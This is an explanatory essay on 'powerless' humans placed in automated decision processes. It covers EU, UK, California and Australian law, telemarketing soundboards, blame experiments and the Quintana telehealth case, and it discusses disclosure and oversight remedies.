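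The regulations took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. They will have to tell people about the technology in advance, explain on request how they used it, and generally either let people opt out or offer an appeal to a human who can overturn the result.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively, whether or not the decision is automated. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay alert to the tendency to trust machines too much. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

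Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are on the high-risk list, but these duties, originally due to start on 2 August 2026, don't apply yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that an amending regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring. The amendments came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

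| Rule | What the human needs | If no human qualifies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22 | Authority and competence to change the decision, and all the relevant data (according to the guidelines) | The decision is unlawful unless an exception applies | In force |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | Meaningful involvement in taking the decision | The decision is usually lawful, with safeguards | In force |
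| California's regulations | Ability to interpret the output, analysis of it and other relevant information, and authority to change the decision | The business must give notice and information, and usually an opt-out or a human appeal | In force, but existing users have until 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act Article 14 | Ability to understand, disregard, reverse and stop the system | The system doesn't meet the Act's requirements | Applies to credit scoring from 2 December 2027 |

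Of these rules, only Article 14 applies in the same way however much the human contributes. It also doesn't require the overseer to be the person who deals with the public. A bank could comply by having a well-trained specialist supervise its credit model from head office, while the employee who phones applicants has no power at all.

### An Australian letter that nobody had decided to send

In Europe, a person usually gains protection if she can show that no human really made the decision. An Australian taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, lost his case because no human had really made the decision.

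Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office a large sum, including interest. In December 2014 he received a letter in which the office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, including the interest, by the end of January. He borrowed money and paid on time. The office later told him he still owed interest.

An official had entered information into a computer template, which produced the letter, and he didn't check the text before it went out. The tax office said that nobody had decided to waive the interest. So the official had acted as an interface without realising how much the system was writing in the office's name.

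In 2018 the Full Court of the Federal Court ruled against Pintarich by two judges to one. The majority held that a decision normally requires someone to reach a conclusion through a mental process and some outward sign of that conclusion, such as a letter. Pintarich had the letter, but the official had not reached the conclusion it expressed. There was therefore no decision to waive the interest, and the letter did not bind the tax office.

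Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal idea of a decision had to keep up with technology, since machines make more and more government decisions without any human mental process. He also objected to letting an agency send an official letter that looks like a decision and later disown it because of what an employee was thinking.

His objection seems right about who should bear the risk. Pintarich couldn't tell from the letter how the official had made it, whereas the tax office could have avoided the problem by having somebody read it before posting it. The majority had a point too, since a clerk's typing error shouldn't always commit the government to giving up hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a court could deal with obvious mistakes without requiring a mental process behind every decision.

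Automated decisions can still have legal force in Australia after Pintarich, because several statutes treat a computer's output as the decision of the responsible official. The problem in that case is most likely to arise when an agency uses software to make decisions that no such provision covers.

### Telemarketers who press play

Pintarich's case depended on what was in the official's mind, whereas American telemarketing law has emphasized what the person receiving the call hears.

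Some call centres use "soundboard" technology. An operator listens to the person who answers and presses keys to play recorded clips in reply, such as a greeting, an answer about the price or a polite laugh. This is almost the reverse of Corti and Gillespie's experiments, in which a student spoke words generated by a machine.

Federal rules ban most recorded sales calls unless the consumer has agreed to them in writing. In 2009, staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) told a soundboard company that the ban didn't cover its calls, because a live operator was controlling the conversation. They changed their minds in November 2016. Consumers had complained of calls that didn't respond properly to what they said, and some operators were handling several calls at once. The staff also returned to the wording of the rule, which covers any call that "delivers a prerecorded message", as a soundboard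 call does even if the operator gives one consumer her full attention.

An industry group sued over the FTC staff's letter. In 2018 a federal appeals court dismissed the case without deciding whether the staff were right, because the letter was advice rather than a final action by the FTC. In 2020 the Federal Communications Commission reached a conclusion similar to the staff's under a separate law on automated calls. Since a 2025 Supreme Court ruling, federal trial courts no longer have to follow the Commission's reading of that law.

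If a woman says that she is busy, one operator may play a goodbye and another may play the next part of the sales pitch. The operator can therefore affect how the call goes, and at least to that extent is in the loop by the fixed-output test. The rule still applies, because regulators were trying to protect people from recorded sales calls and the woman hears a recording however skilled the operator is.

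### A bank employee reads out a refusal

Suppose the delivery driver applies to a bank for a €5,000 loan to buy a used van. A credit agency sends the bank a score of 540, and the bank's program refuses everyone who scores below 600. An employee phones to tell her. He can see the score and the refusal, but he can't approve the loan, and nobody else at the bank has looked at her application.

Under Article 22, the bank has made a solely automated decision, and the phone call doesn't change that. The Amsterdam court would want evidence that the man who phoned the driver had affected the result, and there is none. The bank may argue that it needs automation to handle loan contracts. Even if that argument succeeds, the bank must let her ask for human intervention, which he can't provide because he has no authority to change the answer. Following SCHUFA, the agency has probably made an automated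 decision too, so she can ask it how it arrived at 540.

In Britain, his involvement wouldn't be meaningful either, but the refusal would probably be lawful as long as the bank provided the safeguards. In California, the program would count as automated decision-making technology, because he fails at least two of the three conditions. That might not help the driver much, because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial-privacy law already covers, including much of what a bank collects for a loan. Federal lending law entitles her to the main reasons for the refusal, whether a person or a program made the decision.

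Once the AI Act's duties apply to credit scoring, the bank would need someone other than this employee as its human overseer, but it could still have him answer the phones.

These rules mostly treat the employee the same way. They differ more when the bank gives him a little more to do. In one variation, he reads each applicant's whole file and can approve loans below the cut-off, but he approves only one in a hundred. In another, he interviews every applicant before the refusal but still can't approve anyone.

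| Test | Only reads out the refusal | Reads the file and may approve, but rarely does | Interviews applicants but can't approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 guidelines | Solely automated | Human decision, if the review is genuine | Solely automated |
| SCHUFA, applied to the agency's score | The score is a decision | The score is probably a decision | The score is a decision |
| Amsterdam appeal court | Symbolic | The bank must show how he affects results | The interview helps the bank, but his lack of authority should outweigh it |
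| EDPS | Automated | Presume automation and add effective oversight | Automated |
| UK | No meaningful involvement | Probably meaningful | Probably not meaningful |
| California | Covered | Not covered, if he analyses the file | Covered |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Can't be the overseer | Could be the overseer, with training | Can't be the overseer |

The cautious reviewer in the middle column is the hardest case. His bank refuses 99 percent of applicants with low scores, which is surely "almost all cases", so the agency probably still owes the driver an explanation. But the bank's refusal may be a human decision under Article 22, because the reviewer had the authority to decide, read the file and made up his mind. The driver could then demand the logic of the score from an agency she has never dealt with, while her bank would have no such duty to explain its refusal.

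The employee who interviews applicants may be the one most likely to mislead them. The driver could spend half an hour telling him about her new contract and her brother's offer of help, and reasonably believe he was considering them. If she challenged the refusal, the bank could truthfully say it had interviewed her first, as Uber did with the fourth driver. She would need to find out whether the employee had the power to approve her application, and a court that considered only whether an interview took place might never examine that.

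Pintarich doesn't apply directly to a private bank, so suppose the lender is an Australian government agency and no statute treats its program's output as an official's decision. The employee reached no conclusion about the driver's loan, so on the Pintarich majority's reasoning, the driver might not have received a decision at all. That would make the refusal less final, but it could also leave her without a decision to challenge.

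The telemarketing rules don't affect an employee who tells a loan applicant in his own voice that her application has failed. If he were selling loans and pressed keys to play recorded clips, the FTC staff would treat his calls as prerecorded, even if he listened to the whole call and had full authority to approve the loan.

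## What a human without power costs and gives the affected person

When the bank's employee phones the delivery driver to tell her about the refusal, she will probably explain her situation. She has a new contract, her brother has offered to help, and the van would let her take on more work. The employee listens politely, but nothing she tells him can change the answer. She doesn't know that, because she is talking to a person and has changed people's minds before.

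Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call the human in such cases a "bait-and-switch". The human's voice puts the affected person at ease and leads her to expect a hearing, but the human has no power to grant her anything. A refusal on a web page might disappoint her just as much, but she wouldn't argue with it.

### Appealing to the wrong person

Suppose the driver has 30 days to ask the bank for a proper review. She spends the first week collecting documents for the employee, who promises to add them to her file, and then waits two weeks for an answer he has no power to get. That leaves her nine days. If she thinks she has already appealed and lost, she may never ask for the review.

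This false recourse harms her less if the bank offers no review, because she loses some time and some hope but no real chance to have the decision reviewed. If a review does exist, the call could even help her, provided the employee began by telling her about it. The harm depends on what she believes about him and on what she would otherwise have done with the three weeks.

People who wrongly think a machine decided make a different mistake. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues point out that a social-media user whose post has disappeared may blame automation when a human reviewer made the error and more automation might solve the problem. The driver at least complains to the right company, but her complaint stops with someone who can't act on it.

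### Who takes the blame

She may also be angry with the employee. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) explains why the nearest person so often takes the blame for a system's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with little control takes the moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology, even if nobody planned it. Elish also calls such operators "liability sponges" because they absorb responsibility that a complicated system leaves unassigned.

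One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. The plant's managers had also struggled for weeks with the pipe whose blockage set off the accident, and had chosen not to shut down the reactor. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times blamed the accident primarily on "human error" in a front-page headline.

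The fatal Uber crash in Arizona followed the same pattern. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system disabled the Volvo's own safety features, which would probably have stopped the car in time. The local police chief nevertheless told a reporter that Uber was likely not at fault, and left open the possibility of charging the driver. Elish's complaint is that the driver attracted blame that belonged partly to people who had made the crash more likely and were nowhere near the car. This holds even if the driver was careless, as she may well have been.

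Those operators and that driver could at least have acted differently. The bank employee couldn't have approved the loan, so he deserves none of the blame for the refusal.

#### What the experiments found

Researchers have run several experiments on how people divide blame between humans and machines, but none included a person who only reads out a result. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022), 250 people read about a car that had been driving itself and suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, she had been paying attention, she had been using the car's entertainment system, or her mind had wandered.

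Participants recognised that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but they didn't blame her less for it. On a 100-point scale, they assigned the driver about 65 points more responsibility than the vehicle and 56 more than its manufacturer. Distraction added 10 points to the driver's score. It made no significant difference whether she had been looking for a podcast or daydreaming.

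Beckers and colleagues think the participants should have assigned less responsibility to drivers with less ability. The participants' judgment is defensible in the podcast case, because a driver who chooses to look away causes her own inability. It is harder to defend for the daydreamer, because people's minds wander involuntarily when they supervise a machine for a long time.

Earlier studies that Beckers and colleagues cite found that people shift blame to the vehicle or its maker when the car has no steering wheel, pedals or other way to override it. So whether a person has controls seems to affect blame much more than whether she could have used them in time.

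*In the loop, out of sync* (2026) found a similar result with a hospital scenario. In two experiments, 780 people read that an AI triage tool had wrongly given a patient low priority and that the patient had died. They then judged the tool, a nurse, the hospital's IT staff and its board. The nurse received about the same blame whether she had to authorise each decision or stepped in only when necessary. She received far less blame when she had no control once the tool was running.

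The second experiment also varied the quality of the system. A good system responded to the reasons that staff would consider decisive, and somebody involved understood what it could and couldn't do. When the system didn't meet these conditions, participants blamed the IT staff and the board more, but they didn't blame the nurse any less.

In these studies, the nurse outside the loop is the closest match to the bank employee. People blamed her much less, which is encouraging, but the researchers had told them how the system worked. Nobody has told the driver on the phone. To her, the employee seems to control the decision, so she will probably blame him as if he did.

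*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies, with about 1,800 participants, on how people divide responsibility for wrongdoing at a bank. In the story, a pair of colleagues processed loans and did something wrong, such as discriminating against applicants or lending people more than they could repay. In half the cases the pair was two employees, and in the other half it was an employee and an AI. The story didn't indicate which of the two had made the mistake. Participants divided the responsibility on a slider from 0 to 100, and they gave the employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI. This held even when participants imagined that they were the employee.

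The human didn't always get most of the blame. In the first study, participants assigned 48 points of blame to themselves and 52 to the AI, compared with 41 and 59 when their partner was a colleague. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the effect partly to people seeing an AI as less autonomous than a human. In the study that measured this, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points. The slider may have contributed too, because it made participants divide all the blame between the AI and the employee, with no option to blame the bank's managers or the software company.

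Whether people blame machines more or less than humans depends heavily on the comparison. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) contrasts two experiments. In one, people blamed an automated driver less than a human who made the same error, but in the other they blamed automated drivers more. The paper also separates moral blame from financial responsibility, which people may assign differently.

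If the loan applicant blames the wrong person, the main harm to her is that she asks for the wrong thing. If she gives the employee one star for being unhelpful, the bank may send him on a customer service course, but the cut-off will still be 600.

### Reasons to keep a person who can't decide

A person without power may still be worth having. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider several possible benefits: making a system easier to use, softening grave news, helping people through a change of technology, and perhaps showing respect. Each benefit should be judged by whether it depends on the affected person overestimating what the human can do.

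Making a system easier to use usually doesn't require misleading anyone. A clerk who knows which document is missing is just as helpful to someone who understands that the clerk can't waive the requirement. But some familiar features of technology do mislead people. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues mention lift and pedestrian-crossing buttons that do nothing, and programs that designers slow down because users may distrust an instant answer. An insurance agent who types for half a minute before reading out a refusal that appeared immediately would mislead the caller in much the same way. The caller may feel better, but only because she thinks somebody is working on her claim.

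Brennan-Marquez and colleagues accept that a human face can ease the move to full automation in the short or medium term, but not that this justifies keeping one forever. A car designed in 1899 had a large wooden horse's head on the front so that horses on the road would accept it as one of their own. It doesn't seem to have worked, and horses soon stopped being a problem for cars anyway. An organisation that keeps a human in place to ease a transition should be able to say when the transition will end. The argument also assumes that full automation is the right goal, which people might dispute if they knew about it.

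#### A prognosis on a robot's screen

A painful case from March 2019 tests the idea that a human softens grave news. Ernest Quintana, 78, had chronic lung disease, and according to the Associated Press his family knew he was dying. An ambulance took him to Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Fremont, California. The next day a nurse told his granddaughter, Annalisia Wilharm, that a doctor would be making his rounds, and then a machine with a video screen rolled into the room.

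The doctor on the screen gave the results of a scan. In CBS News' *Bereaved Family Upset Kaiser Used Robot To Tell Father He Would Die*, Quintana's daughter Catherine, who had just left his bedside, says the message was that he had no lungs left and the doctor could recommend only comfort care. Quintana was hard of hearing in one ear, and the machine couldn't get round to the other side of the bed. He died on the Tuesday. A senior vice-president at Kaiser called the case a "highly unusual circumstance", according to the Associated Press.

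Catherine Quintana said that ordinary news would have been fine this way, but that news like this "should be done by a human being and not a machine". A doctor did deliver the news, speaking to Quintana live, and no algorithm had decided anything. The conversation had what *Strange Loops* calls manifest humanity, but the family was still devastated.

The case supports the view that how grave news is delivered matters, whoever it comes from. RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners, published a response by a doctor who had learned to break bad news in a quiet place, with tissues nearby and relatives present. Nobody had taught him to do it face to face, because that seemed too obvious to mention.

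But the case doesn't show that any human presence is enough, because a nurse was in the room and stayed silent, according to MPR News' *In telling man he would soon die, technology overwhelms humanity* (2019). As a relay with no power over the diagnosis, she could still have done Quintana a great deal of good by repeating the doctor's words into his good ear, sitting down beside him and staying to answer questions. We can't tell how much this would have helped, because several things went wrong at once; for example, Wilharm didn't recognise the doctor.

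A relay is easiest to justify for news of this kind. Nobody at the hospital could have given Quintana new lungs, so a nurse who comforted him wouldn't have been hiding a chance to appeal. An insurer's decision to stop paying for a nursing home is different, because somebody could reverse it. If a relay's gentle manner leads Frances Walter's family to accept that decision as they would accept a prognosis, she loses the money because of it.

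The two can also come up in the same conversation. Quintana's lung failure was a fact, but recommending comfort care was a judgement that a family might reasonably want to question. Whoever delivers such news needs to know which parts are open to question and make that clear.

### What is wrong with a face that has no power

The most obvious objection to this arrangement is that it deceives people. Even if the employee never claims to have made the decision, the bank is close to lying if it knows that most customers assume he did, finds this convenient and does nothing to correct it. It would be further from lying if it had no idea what its customers thought.

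Appearances can have a value of their own. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues give the example of American law, which requires judges to step aside from a case if they merely seem biased. This rule keeps people from losing confidence in a process that is fair. The example does little to justify the bank's practice, because its employee gives people too much confidence in a process that lacks the human control they think they see.

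In *Human oversight of AI* (In-Mind), Langer, Baum and Laux are mainly concerned that human oversight can give people too much confidence. They imagine two hospitals that use a program called DocBot to plan treatment. One follows its plans automatically, while in the other a doctor reviews them. Patients may trust the second hospital more because they expect the doctor to catch mistakes, explain the plan or change it. If she can't do any of these things, the extra trust is unwarranted.

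Langer, Baum and Laux suppose that DocBot is right in 90 percent of cases and doctors in 80 percent. A doctor who only reads out DocBot's plan catches none of its errors, so the error rate stays at 10 percent. A patient might think that an error gets through only if both are wrong, which would happen in 10 percent of 20 percent of cases, or 2 percent, if their mistakes were unrelated. Even a doctor with full authority wouldn't get the rate that low, because when she and DocBot disagree she doesn't know which of them is right. A patient who believes the rate is 2 percent has much less reason to get a second opinion.

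Keeping humans without power in place also harms people who never deal with the system. Suppose a city takes away its housing clerks' discretion one rule at a time but leaves the clerks at their desks. If it had replaced the counters with a website, residents would have noticed, and the council would probably have had to defend the change. Because the clerks are still there, nobody asks whether the city should automate housing decisions. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider this a failure of democratic oversight, whether or not residents would have approved. It also leads to poor remedies, because residents who think the clerks are heartless will demand kinder ones.

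### Three ideals and their remedies

How to fix a case of skeuomorphic humanity depends on what the system should have been like. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues set out three possibilities, each with its own remedy.

| The ideal system | Remedy | What people would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, and visibly so | Make the automation obvious, for example by requiring chatbots to identify themselves | How, how quickly and at whose cost |
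| Run by humans, and visibly so | Put someone with real influence back into the process | At what point, with what kind of oversight, and which humans |
| Automated, but human in appearance | Keep the human appearance and design it well | What the appearance is for, and what it sacrifices |

An organization can make a system visibly automated without removing the person. Aja Huang placed the stones for AlphaGo, and nobody was misled into thinking he chose the moves. A motor-vehicle office could keep its clerks and post a sign telling visitors that the clerks can help with the forms but can't make exceptions.

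Putting a human back costs more, and those who would have to pay often automated the process to save money. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues think it takes considerable political will. Putting a human back still seems the right ideal for decisions about nursing-home care, which depend heavily on details that a prediction can miss. Lawmakers can also change the incentives without specifying a human role. Proposals to ban certain automated sales calls would have made calling people much more expensive, restoring some of the friction that automation had removed.

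*Strange Loops* illustrates the ideal of an automated system that seems human with a robot that looks after ill or elderly people, who may benefit psychologically from care that feels human. The comparison with buttons on a screen, which people like although controls don't have to look like buttons, makes this sound harmless, but nobody mistakes those for physical buttons. Similarly, a patient who knows her carer is a robot and enjoys its manner anyway has not been misled. But if a patient would feel lonely or humiliated on finding out that her carer is a robot, the benefit depends on her not knowing, which is much harder to defend. The examples that make this ideal attractive are therefore mostly ones in which the human appearance fools nobody.

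Brennan-Marquez and colleagues emphasise that which ideal fits a particular system is often a political question. One resident may want the housing office to apply the same fixed rule to every applicant, while another wants a clerk who can recognise an unusual case. Neither can argue for what they want while both believe that the clerk already decides.

### Is a human presence respectful in itself?

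Some people would keep a human in the process even when that human makes nothing easier or gentler for the affected person, because they think it shows respect. The strong version of this claim is that sending someone to deliver the result is respectful in itself. The weak version is that respect depends on what the human can do for the affected person.

*A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the data scientist Cathy O'Neil's story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas resident who was unable to get federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error came to light only when "one conscientious human being" looked into the result. If an official had just read out the refusal politely and wished her luck, a human would have been involved, but Taylor still would not have received assistance.

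A defender of the strong claim could say that courtesy matters even when it changes nothing, and the Quintana family would surely agree. But having a silent nurse at Quintana's bedside wasn't enough. He lacked somebody to make sure that he could hear, to answer him and to stay, all of which a person can do without power over the result. The weak claim therefore covers his case as well as Taylor's, as long as "what the human can do" includes more than overturning a decision.

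The little evidence about ordinary opinion supports this. In an experiment by Yurrita and colleagues, a decision-maker's perceived ability and integrity predicted whether people found the process fair, but its perceived benevolence did not. Yurrita and colleagues note that legal scholars, by contrast, defend human intervention as a way to protect dignity.

Huq doubts that any of this justifies a general right to a human decision. Arguments from "dignity" need to define the word, and a 2011 survey found the US Supreme Court using it in five different senses. Huq also rejects a right to take part in a decision for its own sake. American criminal law comes closest to recognising such a right through the right to counsel, but a defendant usually exercises that right by choosing a lawyer to speak for her. On Huq's reading, the law protects her choice of representative, not her personal involvement.

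Human decisions can also be worse than automated ones. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a program that was very good at finding defective water pipes, went back to human judgement, and found far fewer. Where machines make fewer mistakes, Huq would rather give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision".

This damages the strong claim most. If an interest in taking part can't justify a right to a human decision, an interest in having a person present while a machine decides probably can't either. Huq concedes having no complete answer to people who think a state's legitimacy depends on citizens' personal participation, but an official who only announces results would hardly satisfy them.

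The weak claim still holds in a narrower form. A better-calibrated program would make fewer errors like Taylor's, but whoever suffered the next one would still need somebody to find and correct it. This is an argument only for having a person with the power to correct errors. A hospital may also have good reason to send a nurse to a dying man's bedside even if he has no legal right to one.

### Telling people what the human can't do

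If the main problem is a false belief, an organisation could correct it. The bank's employee might begin by saying, "I can't change this decision. The review team can, if you write to them by the 30th, and I can help you with the letter." The motor-vehicle clerk also admitted she had no authority, but only after the driver had run out of arguments.

Most of the benefits worth having should survive such a statement. The clerk can still find the missing document, and the nurse can still sit by the bed. Some of the warmth may survive too. Corti and Gillespie's interrogators found Cleverbot more human when a woman spoke its words, even though they knew she was only repeating them. Customers might accept fewer of the bank's refusals, but if they had accepted them only because they thought a person had considered their case, that never benefited them.

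It is less certain that people would absorb the statement "I can't change this." In another of Corti and Gillespie's experiments, most people who met the speaker thought the words were her own, despite a warning that a chatbot might be supplying them. But the statement is more definite than that warning, which left open whether the words were hers.

The blame experiments also suggest that an employee with no control over a decision does better to say so plainly. People who learned that a driver was less able to prevent a crash still blamed her, whereas people who learned that a nurse had no control over the triage tool blamed her much less. An employee who says his discretion is "limited" may therefore do little to protect himself or to stop the customer from arguing with him.

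Where the statement comes in the call also matters. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues compare efforts to reveal how systems work with privacy policies, which are supposed to let people give informed consent but may do little to achieve that. A sentence about automated decisions in the recording callers hear while they wait would probably do little to inform them either. The bank could test this by having a random half of its employees open with the statement and comparing how many customers in each group asked for a review in time.

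Even when the affected person fully understands the statement, some of the wrong remains. The statement ends the deception and should save the driver her three weeks, but it doesn't give her a review if the bank has none. It also isn't enough for a nursing-home patient whose case somebody should have considered, because the person making the statement still can't help her. Thousands of separate phone calls also wouldn't show the public how much an agency had automated, but the agency could publish how many of its staff deal with the public and how many of those can change a result.

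The statement "There's nothing I can do" also has to be true. It is convenient for an agent who could waive a fee but would rather not, and for a company that wants fewer people to ask. Customers are no more able to check it than the opposite claim. A regulator with access to the company's records could look for agents who tell callers they have no discretion but have waived the same fee for other customers.
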